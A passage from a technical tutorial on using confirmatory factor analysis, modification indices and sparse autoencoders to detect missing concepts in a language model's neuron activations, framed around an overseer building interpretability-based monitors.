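A poor fit shows that at least one restriction in the concept model is false, but not which one. Most researchers look for it with modification indices. A modification index estimates how far chi-square would fall if the software freed one fixed parameter, such as neuron 5's loading on falsehood, and refitted the model. An overseer would also want to know whether the model is missing a whole concept. The indices can help with that only indirectly, because freeing a parameter never adds a factor.

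### A test of one fixed parameter

When the software has fitted the model, no small change in a free parameter makes the data more probable, so the slope of the log-likelihood is zero in all those directions. In the direction of a fixed parameter it usually is not. Let g be that slope and h the curvature of the log-likelihood in the same direction, after allowing for the free parameters to readjust. Then

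expected parameter change = g/h

modification index = g²/h

The expected parameter change estimates the value that a fixed parameter would take if it were freed. The test based on the modification index is a score test, also called a Lagrange multiplier test. If the fixed value is correct, the index follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. Brown and Templin (2020), in *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models*, note that this test requires fitting only the restricted model, whereas comparing likelihoods requires fitting the larger model too. One fit therefore gives an index for every fixed parameter.

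In the simplest case, a model fixes the correlation between two standardised neurons at zero, but their observed correlation is r. The expected parameter change is then r, and the modification index is (N − 1)r². With 500 prompts and r = 0.147, the index is 10.8 and the true fall in chi-square is 10.9. With r = 0.49, the index is 120 and the true fall is 137, so the index is accurate for small errors and too low for large ones. With 100,000 prompts, a correlation of only 0.01 gives an index of 10. The overseer should therefore read the index together with the expected change, which in this case is small enough for the error to be trivial.

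The eight-neuron example has 36 candidates, all fixed at zero in the model. Eight are loadings, and the other 28 are residual covariances, one for each pair of neurons. Larger concept models have far more candidates. Even if the concept model is exactly right, about two of the 36 indices will exceed 3.84 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, raises the threshold to 10.2. Brown and Templin consider some correction of this kind essential. They also advise against freeing several parameters at once, because each index compares the current model with one that has a single extra parameter.

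### A concept that the overseer left out

Suppose some of the prompts are fiction, a concept missing from the overseer's list. Fiction is uncorrelated with falsehood and harmfulness, and it affects neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 with a loading of 0.4. Their unique variances fall from 0.51 to 0.35, which keeps each neuron's total variance at 1.

The correlation between any two of these four neurons rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It rises from 0.49 to 0.65 for neurons 1 and 2 and for neurons 5 and 6, and from 0.147 to 0.307 for the four pairs that link neuron 1 or 2 with neuron 5 or 6. The other 22 correlations do not change.

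The table shows the correlations left over after fitting the two-concept model by maximum likelihood, ignoring sampling noise. They differ from the six leftover correlations of 0.16 that an overseer might expect.

| Pairs | Without fiction | With fiction | Refitted model | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 5–6 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 and 7–8 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 2 with 3 or 4; 5 or 6 with 7 or 8 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
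| 1 or 2 with 5 or 6 | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 or 2 with 7 or 8; 3 or 4 with 5 or 6 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 or 4 with 7 or 8 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

The factor model has no fiction factor, so the software fits the correlations as closely as it can by adjusting the existing parameters. It raises the loadings of neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 to 0.80 and the factor correlation to 0.40. These changes alone would make those neurons correlate too strongly with the other four, so it lowers the loadings of neurons 3, 4, 7 and 8 to 0.63. Together, the adjustments account for two thirds of the extra correlation between the concepts. The largest residual correlations are now between neurons 3 and 4 and between neurons 7 and 8, none of which responds to fiction.

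The overall fit indices show little sign of a problem. The CFI of 0.954 and the SRMR of 0.038 both pass the usual cutoffs, and only the RMSEA of 0.083 fails.

The modification indices are misleading too. With 500 prompts, the residual covariances for neurons 3 and 4 and for neurons 7 and 8 have indices of about 16 and expected changes of 0.13. The four neuron pairs that fiction links across the two concepts have indices of only about 3.4 and expected changes of 0.04, although their true residual covariance is 0.16. No other index exceeds 5. An overseer who freed the parameter with the largest index would conclude that neurons 3 and 4 have something extra in common, and would miss the effect of fiction.

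### Significance, power and size

*Testing Structural Equation Models or Detection of Misspecifications?* (Saris, Satorra and Van der Veld, 2009) proposes a more careful way to read the indices. It first shows that an index depends on features of the model unrelated to the error. In one example, a model with 400 cases wrongly omits a covariance of 0.2. The index for that covariance rises from 3.2 to 20.3 as an unrelated effect in the model grows from 0.1 to 0.9. In another, the model merges two factors that correlate at 0.95, which most researchers would consider harmless. The index rises from 1.1 to 18.1 when the loadings increase from 0.7 to 0.9, so better measurement makes a trivial error look serious.

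Their remedy is to ask how likely the test was to detect an error that matters. The standard error σ of the expected change is the expected change, ignoring its sign, divided by the square root of the index. If δ is the smallest error worth detecting, the power of the test depends only on (δ/σ)². Saris and colleagues suggest δ = 0.1 for a residual covariance and 0.4 for a loading, and count power above 0.75 as high, though they call these values rather arbitrary. There are then four cases:

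| | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|
| Significant index | Check whether the expected change is large enough to matter | The restriction is wrong |
| Non-significant index | The restriction is acceptable | Undecided |

This reading also makes a good overall fit less reassuring. Saris and colleagues revised a model of Dutch pupils' school careers until every fit index was excellent, but the tests of several remaining restrictions had too little power to show whether those restrictions were correct.

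An overseer who applied the scheme to the fiction example would still reach the wrong conclusion. For neurons 1 and 5, σ is 0.023, so the power to detect a residual covariance of 0.1 is about 99%. The index of 3.4 is not significant, so the overseer would accept the restriction. Even if sampling noise pushed the index above 3.84, the expected change of about 0.04 would look too small to matter. This can happen because, as Saris and colleagues explain, the expected change is a trustworthy estimate only if the other restrictions are approximately correct. Here the restrictions on five other residual covariances are also wrong.

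Two different corrections can fit equally well, in which case researchers can only use subject knowledge to choose between them. For example, in a model with one factor and four neurons, freeing the residual covariance between neurons 1 and 2 gives exactly the same fit as freeing the one between neurons 3 and 4.

### One shared cause or several unrelated pairs

Because a single index can be misleading, the overseer needs to look at groups of neurons. Pairs from different concepts are the most informative, because a concept's loadings can absorb much of the extra correlation among its own neurons. In the table, the only clearly positive residuals between concepts link neurons 1 and 2 with neurons 5 and 6. This suggests freeing all six residual covariances among these four neurons at once, as a diagnostic and not as a final model.

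Neurons 3, 4, 7 and 8 then determine the factor correlation, and the estimates return to their true values of 0.7 for the loadings, 0.3 for the factor correlation and 0.16 for the six residual covariances. The fit becomes perfect, with 13 degrees of freedom left. Following the largest indices and freeing the six covariances among neurons 3, 4, 7 and 8 instead does not give a perfect fit. That model can reproduce the remaining correlations within and between the concepts only if neurons 1 and 7 correlate at 0.23, but they correlate at 0.147.

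The overseer still has to find out whether the six covariances have one cause. Write θ₁₅ for the residual covariance of neurons 1 and 5, and l₁ for neuron 1's loading on the suspected concept. If a single concept produces all six covariances, each is a product of two loadings, so θ₁₅ = l₁l₅. It follows that

θ₁₂θ₅₆ = θ₁₅θ₂₆ = θ₁₆θ₂₅

because each product contains the same four loadings. This is the tetrad condition, the same relation that ruled out the second overseer's single concept in the first example, now applied to what the known concepts leave over. With fiction, all three products are 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256.

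Suppose instead that neurons 1 and 5 both respond to quotation marks, and neurons 2 and 6 both respond to dates. Then θ₁₅ and θ₂₆ are 0.16 and the other four covariances are zero. The product θ₁₅θ₂₆ is 0.0256 and the other two products are 0, so no single concept could explain both nonzero covariances.

Products of small estimates are noisy, so comparing two models is a better way to test the condition. The first model has the six free covariances. The second replaces them with one new factor that has four loadings and is uncorrelated with the other factors, which leaves it with two more degrees of freedom. If there is a single cause, the second model's chi-square will exceed the first's by more than 5.99 in only 5% of samples.

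The test needs at least four neurons, just as the test for a broader concept needed four narrower ones. If a missing concept affects only two of the recorded neurons, the overseer cannot tell it apart from an isolated residual covariance.

### Searches that find chance patterns

A specification search is a series of such changes, each chosen because it improves the fit to the same data. MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz published the best-known evidence against relying on these searches in 1992. *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?* (Green and Thompson, 2010) describes how MacCallum and colleagues tested a search on 3,694 hospital employees' answers to a questionnaire about work. They first noted which four parameters the search would free in the full data, then repeated it in ten samples at each of eight sizes. No sample of 100 to 250 people led to the same four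 changes as the full data, but 20% of the samples of 400 people did, and 60% of those of 1,200.

Green and Thompson repeated the exercise with 1,000 simulated samples at each size, and also varied the number of candidates.

| | 200 cases | 500 cases | 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four changes, 69 candidates | 17% | 46% | 78% |
| Same four changes, 178 candidates | 6% | 21% | 39% |
| Average share of the four found within eight steps, 69 candidates | 82% | 94% | 99% |
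| Average share of the four found within eight steps, 178 candidates | 69% | 90% | 98% |

They conclude that searches can suggest hypotheses if the sample is large, the list of candidates is short and the search continues past the first few steps, but that searches generally cannot support strong conclusions. They warn that the percentages apply to one model and one set of data.

With 100,000 prompts, chance is a smaller problem than it is for psychologists, at least if the prompts come from many independent families. But a large sample does not ensure that a search finds the true structure. Neither study tested this, because both measured only whether a search in a sample agrees with a search in the full data. In the fiction example, a search would begin with the wrong pair of neurons even with unlimited data.

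Resampling can make a search more stable. Zheng and Bentler (2023), in *Improved LM Test for Robust Model Specification Searches in Covariance Structure Analysis*, simulated a model with 24 variables and three factors, and left out four real parameters. In small samples, the indices of these four varied so much that they were hard to distinguish from the rest. Their method averages the tests over 500 resampled versions of the data, frees the parameters that remain significant, and then removes any that are unnecessary. With 100 cases it identified only the four missing parameters, while ordinary likelihood comparisons also flagged five that were not missing, but with 350 cases it added one false parameter. All four missing parameters were loadings on factors already in the model, so the simulation does not show how well the method would handle a missing factor.

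Averaging over different subsets of variables, as in *AI Cartography*, is another safeguard. Neither kind of averaging confirms a model found by searching. Cribbie (2000) points out that changes suggested by the data provide no substantive evidence that the model is valid. A modified concept model is a new hypothesis, and the overseer has to test it on prompts not used in the search.

### Adding the factor and naming it

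If the tetrad condition holds, the overseer can add a third factor on which neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 load. Chen and colleagues' rule for identifying concepts allows this because one group of neurons loads on falsehood and the new factor, and another on harmfulness and the new factor, so the two groups share only the new factor. The model has 15 degrees of freedom, so new data can contradict it. The new prompts should come from different families and again include both fiction and non-fiction.

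A good fit on new prompts would show that a third source of shared variation exists, but not that it is fiction. To name it, the overseer can estimate the new factor's value on every prompt and read the prompts with the highest and lowest values. In the example, the best estimate is

0.295 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₆) − 0.211 × (x₃ + x₄ + x₇ + x₈)

The subtraction removes much of what falsehood and harmfulness contribute. Without it, the top of the list would contain many prompts that are simply false and harmful.

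The ranking will still be rough because the squared correlation between this estimate and the true factor is only 0.47. Two variables that satisfy the model equally well could correlate at about −0.05. The overseer should record more neurons that respond to the suspected concept before relying on individual scores.

Reading the top prompts may also suggest several names. If the prompts are all short stories, they probably also contain dialogue, past tense and invented people. The overseer can separate these features by writing new prompts that vary one at a time, such as news reports with a lot of dialogue and stories with none. If "fiction" is the right name, neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 should respond to the stories whatever their style, and neurons 3, 4, 7 and 8 should not respond to them when falsehood and harmfulness are held constant. If this is confirmed, a monitor for false claims would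 do better to use neurons 3 and 4 than neurons 1 and 2, which also respond to fairy tales.

### Missing concepts that leave the fit perfect

Some missing concepts cause no misfit, so modification indices cannot be used to find them. This happens when a concept never varies across the prompts, for example because all of them are fiction.

A missing concept can also go undetected if it affects only the neurons of one known concept. Suppose fiction affects only neurons 1 to 4, the falsehood group, again with a loading of 0.4 on each. All six correlations within the group rise to 0.65. The model can reproduce them with loadings of 0.81, and a drop in the factor correlation from 0.3 to 0.26 keeps the correlations between neurons in different groups at 0.147. The fit is perfect, but a quarter of the variance of the factor called "falsehood" is now fiction. If fiction affected only neurons 1 and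 2, the model would no longer fit, but the overseer would see an isolated residual covariance and could not tell whether a concept caused it.

When fiction affects all eight neurons equally, its effect looks like a correlation between the two concepts. Neurons for the same concept then correlate at 0.65, and neurons for different concepts correlate at 0.307. Loadings of 0.81 and a factor correlation of 0.307/0.65 = 0.47 reproduce these values exactly, so the overseer would conclude that falsehood and harmfulness are more closely related than they are. Balanced prompts would help expose the mistake, since the factor correlation should then be near zero.

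An overseer who already suspects that a particular concept is missing can detect the last two cases by refitting the model to non-fiction prompts alone. The covariances within and between the concepts would fall. The original fit gives no reason to try this, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the list of concepts is complete.

### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) instead look for missing concepts through contradictions between known ones. They give the example of a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but moving down towards the centre of a round Earth shortens both. The contradiction arises because the traveller has no concept of depth.

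To turn this into a measurement, they train two models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model predicts the known concepts and then uses only those to predict an outcome, which gives a direction in activation space for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder supplies a dictionary of other directions, any of which might be a missing concept. Let Z be the similarity between the directions of two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to one dictionary direction. The three are frustrated if

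sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂)

For example, the two known directions may oppose each other while the third is similar to both. The frustration of the two concepts is the largest absolute value of S₁S₂ among the dictionary directions that satisfy this condition, or zero if there are none.

The result depends on the similarity measure. Ordinary Euclidean similarity treats all directions in activation space equally. Parisini and colleagues also use a task-aligned geometry, which weights each direction by how much moving along it changes a separate classifier's prediction of the outcome. They average this over inputs the classifier is unsure about.

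They simulated the traveller's problem 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one, where depth is unrelated to the two distances. In the task-aligned geometry, the average frustration was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p = 0.0054). The Euclidean version did not distinguish the two (p = 0.118).

A missing concept can raise the score without contradicting the relations between the known concepts. In 600 further simulated datasets, the average score was 0.037 when the missing concepts opposed those relations, 0.028 when they reinforced them, and 0.016 when they were independent of the known concepts. Some of the increase therefore comes from any missing concept that correlates with the known ones.

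One of the two tests on real data used sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, and the other used photographs of gulls and terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which correlates positively with both. Adding intensity to the bottleneck model reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488). For the photographs, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and adding a solid wing pattern also reduced the frustration between them, with the same p-value. The Euclidean measure showed no difference in either test.

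This is fairly weak evidence. Both p-values are barely below 0.05, and they come from ten rounds of cross-validation that share most of their training data, so the comparisons are not independent. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and chose it because it formed a frustrated triple. The tests show that the score falls when someone adds the right concept, but not that an overseer could use it to find an unknown one.

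The method probably detects different omissions than factor analysis does. In the example, fiction is uncorrelated with falsehood and harmfulness, like depth on the flat Earth, so it should not cause frustration. It does leave residual covariances, because it affects the same neurons. Sentiment intensity could be the opposite case. If it correlates with positive and negative sentiment but does not directly affect the neurons that measure them, a two-factor model fits those neurons perfectly, and only a method that uses data from beyond those neurons could find it.

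## Factor analysis compared with sparse dictionary learning

Parisini and colleagues took their candidates for missing concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are the usual tool for dictionary learning, which means searching a network for concepts without listing them first. Like CFA, an SAE describes activations as weighted sums of directions. In CFA most of the loadings are zero, so each concept affects only some of the neurons, whereas in an SAE most of the factors are zero, so only a few concepts are active on each input.

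### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts the activations for one token into a longer list, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the vector of activations. Each row of the encoder W_enc corresponds to a dictionary entry, and multiplying a by that row measures how strongly a points in the entry's direction. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. ReLU, the simplest version, sets negative values to zero, while TopK keeps only the k largest values. The result is the sparse code f. Each column of the decoder W_dec holds one entry's direction, and the reconstruction â is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its number in f. The two b terms are constants.

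Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, that favours codes with few, small active entries. TopK SAEs need no penalty because k limits the number of active entries.

A dictionary for two neurons might contain three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can then be written exactly as either 2d₃ or 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2 for the first code and 2.8 for the second, so training favours the first, which represents the input with one concept instead of two.

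### What each method assumes

| | CFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the zeros | Loadings | Factor values on each input |
| Source of the zeros | The analyst, in advance | The encoder, for each input |
| Other choices made in advance | Number and names of the factors | Dictionary size and sparsity |
| Number of factors | Fewer than the measured variables | Usually many times more |
| Correlations between factors | Estimated from the data | Not part of the model |
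| Noise | A separate unique variance for each variable | One squared error for all variables |
| Evidence against the hypothesis | Covariances that differ from the implied ones | No built-in test |

Sparse dictionary learning can use far more factors than exploratory factor analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on the 2,304 residual-stream coordinates of Gemma 2 2B. Under Steiger's rule of thumb, an exploratory factor model of the same coordinates could have at most 2,236 factors.

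How each method treats noise determines which coordinates it can use. An SAE's squared error weights errors equally across neurons. If one neuron has a lot of variance that it shares with no other, the SAE can lower its loss by using a dictionary entry for that neuron alone, whereas CFA assigns the variance to Ψ. But equal weighting also means that the SAE's codes and errors stay the same if we rotate the activations and adjust the encoder and decoder to match. Unlike CFA, an SAE therefore works as well on the residual stream as on neurons.

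An SAE can mix correlated concepts when it is allowed too few entries per input. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and usually occur together, and the SAE may use only one entry per input. With a separate entry for each concept, it can rebuild only half of (1, 1). A single entry that points halfway between them rebuilds all of it, so training favours the blend. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports this effect in small simulations with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4, even though the features' true directions were at right angles. CFA would estimate the correlation as a separate number.

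Training an SAE produces a dictionary for any data, so it cannot refute an overseer's concept model. Good reconstruction shows that some sparse description fits the data, but the overseer has not specified in advance which one should.

Describing activations as weighted sums has some theoretical support. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat text as the product of hidden discrete concepts. They prove that the representation from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities, given the text so far, of the possible combinations of concepts. The proof assumes, among other things, that the text nearly determines the concepts. The result does not support sparsity, because a log-probability is zero only when the combination is certain.

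### How sparse factors fix the rotation

Covariances alone cannot distinguish a set of factors from a rotated version of it, but the data contain other information about the rotation if the factors are independent and not normally distributed. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) uses this to explain why rotation works. The explanation relies on Maxwell's theorem, which states that the joint distribution of independent variables is unchanged by every rotation only if the variables are normally distributed. For decades, textbooks had taught that rotated factors have no statistical justification because covariances cannot identify them, while noting that rotation often makes factors easier to interpret.

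Suppose that falsehood and harmfulness are independent factors, and each is 0 on 90% of inputs and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 3 for a normal variable and 0.1/0.1² = 10 for each of these factors. If we rotate them by an angle θ, the kurtosis of each new factor is

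3 + 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

After a 45-degree rotation, the factors have a kurtosis of 6.5 and are non-zero on 19% of inputs instead of 10%. The original factors have the heaviest tails and the most zeros, so we can recover them by searching for the rotation with the highest kurtosis.

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, does essentially this. Psychologists usually apply it to the loadings, to find a rotation with many small loadings and a few large ones. Rohe and Zeng also apply it to the factor values, and prove that varimax recovers these values if they are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. Any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets the kurtosis condition. They demonstrate the method on a table that records which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. When they plotted pairs of principal components, the articles formed streaks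 that pointed in various directions from the centre. Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes, so that most articles had values near zero on most factors.

In the balanced prompts that suit CFA, each concept is present in half the inputs, which gives a yes-or-no factor a kurtosis of 1. Rotating two such factors by 45 degrees raises the kurtosis to 2. Varimax favours higher kurtosis, so applying it to the factor values would return two equal blends instead of the two concepts. An overseer using varimax would need prompts in which the concepts are rare. Varimax also assumes that the factors are independent, so a correlation of 0.3 between falsehood and harmfulness would violate its conditions.

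In their *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) prove that varimax needs a number of inputs on the order of the square of the number of factors, and that it almost certainly fails with far fewer. With one factor per concept, 100 concepts would require on the order of 10,000 inputs, and 10,000 concepts would require on the order of 100 million. These figures are optimistic because the proof assumes that the analyst sees the rotated factor values without noise.

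### When a dictionary is unique

Varimax rotates as many factors as the model has, but an SAE's dictionary has more directions than there are coordinates, so fixing the dictionary requires a different argument. In the example above, two codes with at most two active entries gave the same activations, (1.2, 1.6), so if an SAE may use two entries per input, the reconstruction doesn't determine which code is right. The spark condition rules this out by requiring that different codes with at most k active entries always give different activations. The three directions in the example satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

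Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that sparse data can determine the whole dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. In simplified form, the conditions are that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, the data include enough inputs, and the active entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Noise below a certain limit shifts the recovered directions only in proportion to its size.

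Their condition on combinations closely resembles Chen and colleagues' rule for which concepts a factor model can identify. Each entry must be the only one that belongs to every set of active entries containing it. For example, the condition fails if sarcasm occurs only in false texts, because every set that contains sarcasm then also contains falsehood. Chen and colleagues apply the same rule to the sets of concepts that affect each neuron. An overseer can therefore separate two concepts by finding either neurons that respond to one without the other or inputs that contain one without the other.

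The number of inputs in the theorem is far beyond what anyone could collect. For m entries with k active, the sufficient number is

N = m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. For 16 entries with 3 active, N is 17,936. For 16,384 entries with 64 active, a typical size for a small SAE, N has 187 digits. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Checking the spark condition is also computationally intractable in general.

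The theorem also covers only dictionaries that reconstruct the data almost exactly, and training may stop at a poor solution. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012) show in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* that, under a probabilistic model of sparse signals, the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability. However, the loss can have other minima, and training may end in one of them.

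Knowing the dictionary does not always determine which concepts are active on a given input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different entries. Factor scores are similarly indeterminate, since knowing the loadings does not fix a factor's value on each input.

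To measure the problem, they also trained pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but on the same token, only about 40% of the entries active in either SAE were active in both. Allowing negative codes raised this figure to 63%. Their most elaborate version also discourages overlap between directions that are active together, and refines each code in five steps. With this version, the overlap between active entries was 99.7% on simulated data but only 37.5% on Pythia. A monitor that depends on particular entries would therefore give different results depending on which SAE the overseer trained.

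### Agreement between training runs

The theorems leave open whether real SAEs converge on the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired entries across the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same entry in the other SAE. Only 42% of the entries were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B.

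Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these entries were easy to interpret, so a single training run misses meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, where they report an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched directions of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The two results can be reconciled, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. If 60% of directions matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but 40% would fail Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

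The largest study so far suggests that the disagreement has a structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
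|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstructed better were less stable. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK entries were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

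The unstable entries were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the network's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable entries did much more damage.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries from different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had random directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but directions from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails there. The result resembles the rotational indeterminacy of exploratory factor analysis. The finding is less informative for GPT-2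 than for the simulation, because GPT-2's unstable entries still spread over about 60% of the available dimensions.

In a control that repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable entries almost disappeared, although automated descriptions of the entries could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned than a plausible description is. But stability doesn't show that the entries are correct, because an SAE could blend correlated concepts in the same way with every seed.

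### Recovery of known features

Researchers test whether SAEs recover the right features by planting known features in simulated activations. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active entries per batch instead of per input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance.

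In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. This is a problem for an overseer, because most of the concepts worth monitoring are rare in ordinary text.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. They measured how well each dictionary entry detected its closest feature using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes with access to the true labels averaged 0.97 on the most common features, so the SAEs missed some information that was present. The type of SAE with the best reconstruction was among the worst at finding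 the features.

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Across the tests, these versions did almost as well as the ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Versions with random parts | Ordinary SAEs |
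|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the network's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears, because a dictionary entry can learn quite a lot while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction. The results do show that good scores on these measures don't by themselves establish that an SAE has found the network's own features.

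The dictionary size also affects which concepts an overseer sees. In a larger dictionary, several narrow entries may replace one general entry, which researchers call feature splitting. A general entry can also be inactive on inputs that a narrower entry covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an entry for words starting with L that is inactive on "lion" because that word has its own entry. The number of entries for falsehood therefore depends on the dictionary size as well as on the network.

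### A separate factor model for each region

Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analysers is an alternative to SAEs that uses factor analysis itself. For an activation in region k, the model is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centre of the region, W_k holds the loadings of its ten factors, and ε has a diagonal covariance table that all regions share. To get starting values for the centres, the researchers first grouped four million activations into clusters. The largest version, with 32,000 regions, has 352,000 directions in total, counting centres and loadings, but it usually describes an input with the 11 that belong to one region. It is therefore also sparse, except that directions become active in fixed groups.

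Shafran and colleagues tested whether the model can locate the part of the activations that carries a specific piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. They changed only that part and checked whether the network's answer changed as it should. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simple baseline, and DAS uses labelled examples to learn where the information is.

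| Network and information | PCA | SAE | Mixture of factor analysers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2, position of the correct option | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
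| Llama 3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1, position of the correct option | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE in every row, but most of this success comes from the regions rather than the factors. Using only the centres on Gemma hardly changed the accuracies for continent, language and country. The factors made a clear difference only for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, where accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without them.

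They also tried steering, which means changing the activations to make the network write about a chosen concept. Moving activations towards a region's centre achieved about twice the median score of using SAE directions on Gemma, and a median about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Prompting the network worked better than either method. These experiments also used the centres, so they provide little evidence on whether the factors within a region correspond to concepts.

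Because the analysis is exploratory, the fit determines the subspace that a region's ten factors span but not the ten individual axes. The researchers therefore judged an activation's position in the subspace as a whole when they compared the method's interpretability with that of SAEs. Elsewhere they labelled the two ends of individual axes as semantic or syntactic, but those labels are less reliable because another training run could return different axes for the same subspace.

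An overseer could make the model confirmatory by fixing some loadings within a region at zero, but would have to use neurons instead of the residual-stream coordinates that Shafran and colleagues analysed. The test would cover only how concepts vary within that region. If true and false claims fall into different regions, the difference between them is in the regions' centres, which the test would miss. An ordinary CFA on all the prompts would include that difference, because distances between centres contribute to the overall covariances.

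### Using an SAE to propose concepts and CFA to test them

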